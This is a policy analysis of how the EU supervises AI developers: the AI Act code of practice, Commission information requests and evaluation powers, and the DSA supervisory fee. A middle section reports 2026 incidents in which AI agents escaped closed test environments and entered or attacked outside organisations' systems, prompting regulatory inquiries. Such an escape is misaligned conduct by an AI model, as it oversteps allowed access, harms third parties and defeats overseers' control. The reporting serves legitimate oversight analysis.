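This strategy depends on the regulator detecting cheating quickly and making strict supervision noticeably worse than light supervision. In an invented example, keeping its promises under light supervision costs a signatory €4m a quarter. Breaking them costs €1m a quarter until the AI Office notices, after which strict supervision costs €7m a quarter. Over three years, keeping its promises costs the company €48m. Cheating costs €72m if the AI Office notices after two quarters, but only €42m if it takes seven. If strict supervision cost only €5m a quarter, cheating would save the company money even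 if the AI Office noticed after four quarters, because the total would be €44m.

In the first year, the leniency was worth less than it appeared. The European Commission promised not to reproach signatories for violating the Act if they didn't carry out every commitment at once. Its *General FAQ* is less firm, stating that the AI Office will "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. The law firm William Fry's briefing, *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, warned of a two-tier system in which only signatories had protection. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone, so the promise would mainly have mattered if it had later tried to punish conduct from that year. The dialogues may not have been a privilege either, since the Commission describes them as open to providers in general, most of which had signed.

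Since August 2026 the leniency has meant more in practice, and the AI Office can withdraw it. Because signing does not exempt a company from the Act, the Office can refuse a late Model Report from a company it no longer trusts, or move from dialogue to formal powers, but only if it notices a problem. The safety chapter's expert drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, and called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A unit too small to read its reports closely would be slow to notice cheating, and in the example above a company gains from cheating when detection is slow.

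Imposing severe penalties is also politically risky. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that Washington might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on US commercial interests. If companies expect the Commission to hold back for that reason, the most severe penalties will do little to deter them.

The Commission has at least announced that it will treat non-signatories differently. Under its guidelines, they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Commission had no power to compel either until August 2026. The formal requests it sent that month, covered in the next section, are the first evidence of whether it intends to carry out the warning. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with xAI's Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins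 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it did so under the Digital Services Act, so the case is not evidence of how it treats companies that refuse part of the code.

The plan also departs from the theory by rewarding companies for signing. Ayres and Braithwaite would start by trying to persuade every firm, then escalate according to how each one behaved. Under the Commission's approach, Meta could comply fully with the Act and still face more questions than a careless signatory. Signing would be a good guide to conduct if careful companies found it much easier than careless ones did. xAI's choice fits that idea, since it turned down the chapters whose rules it disliked. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret, because a company with good safety practices might also refuse for political reasons.

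### Does the code exceed the law, or did the firms write it?

Companies complain that the voluntary code adds duties that lawmakers never passed. Microsoft's April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, makes this argument most precisely about outside testing. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, let developers choose internal or external testing as appropriate, but the code requires outside evaluators unless an exception applies. Microsoft also argued that few outside experts were qualified and that no agreed standards existed for judging them. Its February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, objected to documents that could reveal trade secrets and to copyright measures that would make companies prove their innocence.

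Microsoft's objection about testing has some support in the text of the Act. The usual reply, that nobody has to sign, is only partly convincing because refusing brings more paperwork and closer scrutiny. The final version of the code addressed some of the complaints. A software lobby group whose members include Microsoft welcomed better protection of trade secrets and a closer fit with the Act, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The German industry association Bitkom also found the code simpler than earlier drafts and closer to the law, but still considered the testing duties too vague.

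Campaigners argue that the companies wrote their own rules. Their evidence is strongest on discrimination, where Google and Microsoft used identical wording to request a change that then appeared in the third draft. They also found that the three consultancies supporting the AI Office had developers among their partners or members, or belonged to a firm that did. Euronews (2025) reported in June that the campaigners were taking this to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read but not control of the text. The companies also lost arguments they cared about, on testing, manipulation and near misses.

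Both complaints can be right because they concern different chapters. Some companies think the safety chapter demands more than the Act allows, and authors wanted the copyright chapter to demand more than it does. Discrimination may again get less attention in enforcement. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

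Ayres and Braithwaite saw that friendly relations between a regulator and its firms could lead to capture. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to take offenders to court. Campaigners had a limited role while experts drafted the code. Now the AI Office receives the unredacted reports, and outsiders checking whether a signatory is keeping its promises must rely on published summaries and what officials choose to disclose.

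## The European Commission's formal information requests to AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to compel developers of general-purpose AI models to answer its questions. Before then, its AI Office relied on what companies chose to tell it, including reports that signatories of the code of practice had promised. The Commission first used the new power within four weeks, writing to about thirty companies. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal cases against two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests.

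### From a question to a fine

The AI Act gives the Commission four main powers over model developers. It can demand information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), require changes (Article 93) and impose a fine (Article 101). The powers become more severe in that order, but only a fine requires the Commission to open a formal case.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting information, but it doesn't have to. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, current law allows the Commission to request the documents that a developer must already keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must reply,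 and it remains responsible for any error even if its lawyers send the answer.

The AI Office supervises both AI models and the AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, but its powers over the two differ. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request for information about such a system, and risks a fine only if its reply is misleading. When investigating a system, the Office can also visit the company's premises and interview people, whereas for the underlying model it relies on written answers and access to the model.

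The Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt a request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel's requests for information need the approval of at least a third of its members, or 20 people. The panel can also vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model or ask for changes.

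The Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's answers are insufficient or the panel has raised an alert about systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted about two weeks before enforcement began, sets out the Commission's powers in an evaluation. It can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and access to the computers that run it. Its evaluators may inspect and alter the system while they use it, and may have every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off the logs that would record what the evaluators do, because a developer that could watch the tests might learn what to prepare for.

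The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, but finding them could be difficult. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. Signatories of the code of practice generally have to use outside evaluators, so many of the best-qualified people may already have worked for a developer. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

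Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold another structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that address a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further reason to act. Italy's competition authority ended its case against DeepSeek in much the same way.

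Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The €15m limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500m. A company with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m. Sources disagree on the limit for a misleading answer. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5m, but Mondaq attributes that lower limit to Article 99, which covers false information about AI systems given to national authorities and certification bodies. For model developers, the 3% limit applies to ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation, if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

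The equal limits should make hiding information less attractive. In the earlier worked example, disclosure was the cheaper choice only if the separate fine exceeded €240m, which a 3% limit allows once turnover exceeds €8bn. It is unclear whether the Commission would use most of the limit to punish an incomplete answer.

The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A regulator that threatens delay can win large concessions even with a weak case, but the Commission must show urgency, which makes its power harder to use as a routine threat.

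### What the developer is entitled to

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline.

A developer can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. While answering information requests, it therefore doesn't know what the Commission has already learned from victims, employees or rival developers, which makes it riskier to leave something out. The Commission must then give the developer every document cited in the findings, with other people's secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the evidence in full, but they may not show it to the developer and may use it only for that case and related ones. The Commission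 does not disclose its internal papers.

The Commission must protect the developer's secrets in a similar way. The developer has to mark what is confidential and justify the claim; otherwise the Commission may treat the document as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, the developer has a week to object, and the Commission must then give its reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. These rules partly address the fear that documents given to a regulator will reach a developer's adversaries. But they bind only the Commission, and a court or agency elsewhere could demand the same documents directly from the developer.

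The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information, invitation to a dialogue or demand for access to a model restarts the five years, normally up to a total of ten. A developer also cannot escape a fine by changing regulators, as OpenAI did in Italy, because the Commission fines model developers for the whole EU.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must formally close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks a binding commitment, if the risks from the model change significantly, or if the company's information proves incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

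### The incidents of summer 2026

The Commission acquired its powers just after two developers had admitted losing control of models in testing. In mid-July an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the French site Boursorama (2026). *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, published by the Portuguese news site ECO, reports that more than 700 agents took part. OpenAI disclosed the attack later that month.

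On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during cybersecurity tests. The models should have been working in a simulation. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes their access to the real internet to a configuration error at Irregular, an outside company helping with the tests. In a September review of such incidents, Anthropic counted a fourth. Google reported the same month that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

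These events are close to the dangers the Act is meant to address. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed loss of control and cyberattacks among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must deal with. It also mentioned AI acting outside human control as a risk that had recently drawn public attention.

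### Who received requests, and when

Both companies had briefed the Commission on the incidents by 31 July, two days before its powers began, according to The Financial Express. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Published accounts disagree about the dates and the number of recipients, so the table shows the most likely sequence.

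| Date in 2026 | Recipients | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 July | OpenAI and Anthropic | Informal talks about the incidents |
| Late August | About 10 developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release |
| Late August | About 20 other developers | Copyright and training data |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Specific questions about the incidents |

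Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, a Saturday. That fits a LinkedIn post from the same weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said they concerned copyright and the safety and security of models.

Sources disagree on how many companies received requests. Boursorama reported from the September briefing that more than thirty had received requests about safety or copyright. Mondaq and the consultancy Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) put the copyright group alone at more than thirty. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had been asked about safety and about twenty about copyright, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje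 ryzyko*. Her figures add up to roughly the Commission's original total, so the overall number is probably about thirty.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Since no full list is public, outsiders cannot tell whether companies that had refused to sign the code of practice got more questions, as the Commission had warned. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed and still received two rounds of questions.

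Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October, citing people familiar with the matter. However, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent the questions the previous Friday, 6 November. Her account, given a few days after the event, is more reliable on this point. It also fits KultureGeek's report that each company had received two requests. October may be when the Commission's interest in the two companies became public.

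### What the Commission wanted to know

In its safety requests, the AI Office asked about the security of models and the buildings and computers that house them, including protection against theft by people or other AI systems. It also asked how much access outside evaluators had, what developers did about the evaluators' recommendations, how they monitored models after release, and whether they ran models in environments the models could not escape from. Virkkunen described these questions to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, when the panel held a European Commission special meeting on loss of control.

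According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Nemko Digital reports that Virkkunen gave a similar reason for leaving some developers out, saying the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company could therefore avoid a formal request by talking to the Commission early, but OpenAI and Anthropic received requests even though they had volunteered documents.

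Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had enclosed guidance with the requests on how outside evaluations should be done, because the models had become so advanced that assessing them was increasingly difficult. Such guidance also shows companies which answers the AI Office would like to receive. A company may then improve its testing, or only its description of its testing, and the AI Office will not always be able to tell which from a written reply.

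The November questions were narrower. The Commission asked the two companies how many incidents they had had, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. According to KultureGeek, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office as the law required, but that the reports did not give the office an overall picture.

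She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The developers may still have met their reporting duty, because the code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and a news story can come out sooner. Not every escape from a test will count as a serious incident, either. But when the Commission learns of incidents this way, it depends on journalists to find them.

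Virkkunen gave another explanation, that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. To answer the question about the number of incidents completely, a company therefore has to search its records of past tests for escapes that nobody noticed at the time. If it does not search and the Commission later finds another case, the company may have been negligent, and a negligently incomplete answer can lead to a fine. The question thus works partly as a duty to investigate, which economic theory suggests should accompany a duty to disclose.

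The summer's cases became visible partly because Hugging Face and the other organisations could have reported them. The Commission has fewer ways to learn about an agent that leaves its test environment and does no obvious damage. It can compare answers from the ten or so developers that received the same questions. It has also opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for businesses that build products on the models. An employee who knew of an unreported escape could use the first channel, and the company would have to write its reply without knowing what the employee had said.

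### Whether the Act covers an internal test

A developer's strongest legal defence is that Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The summer's incidents happened during tests, and according to Constantin, lawyers quoted in October argued that this put them outside the Commission's authority.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55, which applies to models with systemic risk, supports this reading because it requires developers to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception seems meant for planned trials, and OpenAI and Anthropic had intended their models to stay inside a closed environment.

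Much may depend on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, it could hardly argue that the work came before the model's release. This is probably one reason the Commission asked which models had caused the incidents. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model that never goes on sale may fall under the Act. If that is right, a developer cannot avoid the law by keeping its most capable models for internal use, though the Commission would still have to persuade a court.

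Timing is also a problem because the attack on Hugging Face and the three incidents that Anthropic announced in July all happened before the Commission could enforce the Act. The Act's duties had applied to new models for a year, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. The Commission might have a safer case over what the companies did afterwards, such as how quickly they corrected their risk assessments or how fully they answered the requests.

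The exemption matters less when the AI Office is only asking questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe and have to show how they manage the risks, so the AI Office can ask about their safety practices whether or not the Act covers a particular test. A company could refuse to discuss a test on the ground that the Act does not cover it, but it would risk a fine if it were wrong. Both companies replied. The AI Office was also somewhat lucky that the companies' own announcements gave it something to ask about.

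### Political pressure and the case for a settlement

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the position on 6 December. KultureGeek dates the replies to 24 November, which would mean the companies took eighteen days to answer. Several headlines from October described an investigation, but by early December the Commission had not announced a formal case.

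A formal case could worsen relations with the United States. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the most important. The Commission can reasonably reply that it also sent requests to Chinese firms, and that American authorities were asking questions about the incidents too, with the Federal Trade Commission demanding documents from both companies. A request for information attracts much less attention in Washington than a large fine, so political pressure may matter more at the later stages.

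The closest precedent for the timetable is the Digital Services Act. Its main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months, followed by others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year. Christoph believes that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission acting. This is plausible, but he does not measure the effect. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have moved about as fast as it did under the Digital Services Act.

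Both sides have reasons to prefer binding commitments to a long case. The companies would avoid a finding against them and a possible fine. In exchange, they might offer independent checks on their test environments or faster reports to the AI Office when a model escapes. The Commission would avoid asking a court to decide whether the Act covers internal tests. If it lost, every other developer could refuse to answer similar questions. Binding commitments would change what the two companies do while leaving that legal question open.

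The legal doubt would probably weaken the terms the Commission could get. In the earlier worked example, the halfway settlement dropped by €40m when the chance of a fine fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The Commission can improve its position with good evidence, most obviously from the replies to its November questions. If the replies show that the escapes were more frequent than the public knew, or that someone in a company had warned about them, the companies will find it harder to call the incidents isolated research accidents.

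The Commission would also need to be able to check a commitment, and a promise to keep test environments closed is harder to check than the on-screen warnings that DeepSeek promised in Italy. The Commission could ask for regular reports or require outside inspections, and it could reopen the case if the reports proved misleading. These measures would all require people who can recognise a bad test environment.

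### Who reads the answers

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen gave these figures to the European Parliament after a member asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

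Forty people can assign four readers to each of ten developers' replies only if they do no other work, and signatories of the code are also sending them safety frameworks, reports on new models and updates on incidents. Judging whether an answer is true also takes longer than reading it. About ten weeks after the first requests, Virkkunen said the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

Evaluating models would take far more staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluation takes five specialists three months, and that half of the safety unit is free to do them. Working on nothing else, that half could complete 16 evaluations a year. If ten developers each released three important models a year, it could examine about half of those models. The AI Office will therefore have to choose a few models and rely on written answers for the rest. For this to work, developers have to believe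 that any answer might lead to an evaluation.

Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the present safety unit, but other parts of the Office also work on these models, so the gap is probably smaller. Hiring the staff may be as hard as funding them, since people who can assess advanced models can usually earn more by building them.

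Information requests cost the Commission less, which may be why it started with them. A few officials can write questions that oblige a company to spend months searching its records at its own expense. The public pays the officials who check the answers, because the AI Act charges developers no annual fee for supervising their models. To expand the AI Office, the Commission has to find money in the EU budget, in competition with the Union's other spending.

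## The European supervisory fee on very large online services

The European Union already charges some technology companies for their supervision, though not under the AI Act. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Commission directly supervises services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 43 requires the companies that provide these services to cover the cost of supervision. Each company's share depends on the size of its service and its ability to pay.

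The fee is assigned revenue, so the Commission can spend it only on this supervision. Companies paid €54.8m at the end of 2025 to cover oversight in 2026. Several then challenged the calculation in court, as some companies had done every year since the fee began. OpenAI will soon join the system because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026.

### How the Commission calculates each bill

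Article 43, as Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces it, requires fees to be proportionate to user numbers and caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) turns these principles into a yearly procedure:

1. By 30 June the Commission publishes an estimate of what supervision will cost in the following year. It counts staff at average cost and adds spending on such things as studies, outside experts, software and travel. It then adds any deficit, or subtracts any surplus, from the last full year.
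2. It gives each service a coefficient according to its average monthly users in the EU. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users gets 1, and each further 10 million adds 0.2, so one with 95 to 104.9 million gets 2. A service that was under supervision for half the year counts for half. Each service's basic share of the cost is its coefficient divided by the total for all services.
3. By 31 August companies send in their latest accounts. The Commission limits each company's fee to 0.05% of the worldwide profit of its whole group in the previous financial year, even if the company runs several services.
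4. It spreads whatever the capped companies do not pay over the others, in proportion to their coefficients. If that takes another company to its cap, the Commission repeats the step until it has allocated the whole sum.

Companies learn their provisional fees by 30 September and have two weeks to comment. The Commission decides by 30 November, and payment is due by 31 December, with interest if it is late.

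After the repeated redistribution, a company with one service pays a fee of min(0.0005π, λUT), where π is its group's worldwide profit (or zero if the group made a loss), λ is the price of one coefficient point, U is the service's coefficient, and T is the fraction of the year the service was under supervision. The Commission in effect raises λ until the fees add up to its estimated costs. Every company below its cap pays the same price per point, and each company that reaches its cap pushes the price up for the rest.

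If a company does not send its accounts, the Commission presumes that its share is within the cap and charges the full amount. A company therefore has a reason to send its accounts only if the cap would lower its bill, so the rule avoids much of the usual difficulty with information that only firms hold.

### A worked example

The bills issued in 2025 totalled €54,819,372, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Suppose that the coefficients of all the services that year added up to 80, and that two of the services had 100 million users each, one belonging to a group with a profit of €10bn and the other to a group that made a loss.

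| | Profitable service | Loss-making service | All other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 2 | 2 | 76 |
| Basic share | €1.37m | €1.37m | €52.08m |
| Cap | €5m | €0 | Not reached |
| Final fee | €1.41m | €0 | €53.41m |

The loss-making service pays nothing, and the price of a point rises from about €685,000 to €703,000 for the other services. The change is small because the loss-making service had only 2 of the 80 points. If loss-making services had 20 points between them, the price would reach €914,000. The profitable service would then pay €1.83m with no change in its own circumstances, a third more than its basic share.

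The fee is at most 0.05% of a company's income, although news reports such as Reuters' *Meta challenges supervisory fee for EU online content rules* (2024) often give that figure as the fee itself. The profitable service in the example pays about 0.014% of its group's profit. Meta may have been charged the maximum in the first year. It put its fee for 2024 at €11m, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*. That is 0.05% of €22bn, roughly Meta's worldwide net income in 2022.

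The capped fees can cover the whole €54.8m only if the groups concerned together make profits of at least €110bn a year. They currently do so easily because they include the American technology giants. The regulation does not seem to provide for a year in which every company has reached its cap and some of the cost is still unpaid.

### What the money bought

The fees charged in 2024 were meant to cover €58.2m of costs in 2025, but the Commission spent only €42.6m. It recruited 80 people that year, later than planned, and its other spending was also lower than forecast. The €15.7m surplus will reduce the estimate for 2027, so companies will get it back through lower bills in late 2026, two years after they paid it.

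The fee paid for about 138 full-time posts, roughly as many people as the whole AI Office had in June 2026. During 2025 the Commission sent platforms more than 80 requests for information, opened four new formal proceedings and imposed its first fine under the Act. The EU budget paid another €3.6m for work that Article 43 excludes from the fee, such as general guidance and monitoring national laws.

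Companies have a reason to scrutinise what the Commission counts as supervision, since the fee passes those costs on to them. One of the larger items in 2025 was €5m for the EU's intellectual property office, which advised on infringements on the platforms. The Commission treats this advice as supervision, but a company might disagree if it thinks copyright enforcement is a matter for rights holders and national courts.

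### Meta's and TikTok's victory over the counting method

Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills in cases T-55/24 and T-58/24. The central issue was how the Commission had counted their users. According to the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) in TikTok's case, companies counted their own users in different ways and some treated their figures as confidential. The Commission said it could not compare these figures reliably in the time it had. It therefore took data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, applied one method to every service and attached a description of the method to each company's bill.

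TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures and asked for more information if it doubted them. The court rejected this argument. The law did not rule out a common method, and the Commission had good reason to use one, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others. A regulator may therefore use its own estimate, even a rough one, instead of the firms' information if it treats all the firms alike.

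The Commission lost because it set out its method for counting users in implementing decisions, which apply existing rules to particular companies. A delegated act adds to the rules, so the Commission must first consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council can object before the act takes effect. The 2023 regulation was a delegated act, but it only listed three possible sources of data for counting users, the last being any other information available to the Commission. The court held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act.

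The Commission had argued that a detailed method would need updating every year and might reveal confidential data. The judges were not persuaded, partly because neither the regulation nor the attached method contained the confidential data.

On 10 September 2025 the court annulled both companies' 2023 fee decisions but kept them in effect until the Commission corrected the fault, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. The court had found no error in the duty to pay, and it feared that immediate refunds would leave the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission therefore kept the companies' money, whereas OpenAI only had to guarantee its Italian fine while it fought the case.

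Because the court had already found one fault, it did not rule on TikTok's other arguments, including its objections to basing the cap on group profits and to redistributing unpaid amounts. Those arguments could affect far more money than the choice of legal instrument. The Commission can probably fix the procedural fault without changing anyone's bill very much. It could adopt a new delegated act or, as de la Vega (2025) points out in *General Court annuls implementing decisions determining the supervisory fee*, amend the existing one.

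### The appeal and the cases filed in 2026

The Commission at first described the ruling as requiring a formal correction, which it had twelve months to make. In November 2025 it appealed both cases to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the appeals concern the choice of legal instrument. The appeals also postpone the deadline, because the twelve months start only when the judgments become final. MLex's *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* reports that the Commission planned to change the rule behind the fee, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a new delegated act.

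Six companies filed actions in 2026 against the fees the Commission set on 26 November 2025. Meta and TikTok have challenged all three annual rounds, and Google the last two. Amazon, the clothes retailer Zalando and the adult site Stripchat challenged the latest. Including the two appeals and three cases about the 2024 fees, eleven cases were pending at the end of March 2026. All the companies had nevertheless paid their 2025 fees on time.

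Google's case about its 2024 bill sets out the main objections most fully. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 February 2025* (2025) summarises its arguments:

- The Commission should have based the cap on the income of Google Ireland, the company it billed, and not on that of its parent, Alphabet.
- Redistributing other companies' unpaid amounts makes Google's fee disproportionate to its number of users.
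- The fee covers some costs that have nothing to do with supervision.

The argument about the cap has some support in the Act, which refers to the net income of the provider. The Commission answers, in the preamble to its 2023 regulation, that the provider can draw on the resources of the whole group. Counting only subsidiaries would also let a group reduce its fee by booking profits elsewhere.

Google's first two objections would be hard to satisfy together. If the Commission counted only subsidiaries' profits, more companies would reach their caps, leaving more unpaid cost to redistribute, so each company would want a low cap for itself but high caps for the others. If the Commission also stopped redistributing, the fees would no longer cover its costs, and taxpayers would have to pay the rest.

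The same is true of user numbers. Zalando complains of "a distorted fee regime" caused by overestimates, according to MLex's *Zalando joins Big Tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). If the Commission in the worked example had counted 100 million users for a service that really had 80 million, correcting the error would save that service about €270,000, which the other companies would have to pay. A successful lawsuit over one bill can therefore require the Commission to recalculate all of them. The General Court noted that a new counting method might change the fees for 2024 as well as 2023.

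Zalando's 2024 complaint was narrower. Table.Media's *Zalando files another lawsuit against Commission* (2024) quotes Zalando's general counsel as saying that the company was not contesting the amount but could not check it without a clear account of the method. This reverses the information problem, since the regulator held the data and the firm wanted to see it.

The fee is small compared with fines under the same Act, but it recurs every year and will rise as the Commission hires more people, so a company that won a better formula in court could save money indefinitely. In the eight months to July 2026 the Commission fined X €120m, the shopping site Temu €200m and its rival AliExpress €550m, which together equal about sixteen years of fees at the 2025 level. User numbers also determine whether a service falls under the Act's strictest rules. In June 2026 Google went to court over the Commission's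 refusal to recategorise its Shopping service, partly to settle how to count users, according to MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026). A favourable ruling on counting could both reduce the fee and remove the extra duties.

### When ChatGPT starts to pay

OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Microsoft's Bing had 119 million and Google Search 364 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a question.

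The new duties include assessing the risks the service poses to minors, elections and fundamental rights, paying for an annual independent audit, and giving approved researchers access to data. They take effect four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the date as "by January 2027", while PPC Land and The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* give it as the end of December.

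The difference slightly affects the fee, because the Commission bills a service for each calendar year in which the duties apply to it. If they start in January, ChatGPT's first fee is for 2027. The Commission would set it by 30 November 2027, and OpenAI would have to pay by 31 December. If the duties applied for a single day in 2026, OpenAI would owe one day's share of that year's fee, a few thousand euros at most.

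ChatGPT's user numbers give it a coefficient of 3.2. If the total cost stayed at €54.8m and the other services' coefficients still added up to 80, ChatGPT's basic share would be about €2.1m. The real figure will differ because the Commission has also designated WhatsApp, Reddit and Roblox in 2026 and may need a larger budget to supervise them.

The fee is capped at 0.05% of the group's profit in the year before the bill, so OpenAI would pay the full €2.1m only if its group had made a profit of at least €4.2bn in 2026. With a profit of €1bn it would pay €500,000, and with a loss it would pay nothing. The preamble to the 2023 regulation cites loss-making companies as a reason for using net income. To claim the exemption, OpenAI would still have to send the Commission its accounts by 31 August 2027.

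If OpenAI does report a loss, the other companies will pay the cost of supervising ChatGPT on top of what they would have paid without it on the list. Google, which sells a competing chatbot, would pay a sizeable part of that extra cost. The other companies will bear the cost in 2027 whatever OpenAI earns, because the fees collected in late 2026 pay for supervision in 2027. A loss in 2026 would extend OpenAI's free period through 2028.

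The profit-based cap makes sense for services such as Wikipedia, which is on the same list as Google Search but is run by a non-profit foundation. But a company can also make a loss because it is spending heavily to grow, and it may still be able to pay a few million euros. A loss-making company with a turnover of €20bn would owe nothing under the present rule, but up to €10m under a cap of 0.05% of revenue.

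### Why the AI Act has no equivalent

The AI Act has no general fee on model developers, but the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend it included a narrower user fee. The Commission would assess certain high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment before sale and charge the company that applied. Even if this fee survived into the final amendments, it would pay for individual assessments, not the supervision of models such as those behind ChatGPT.

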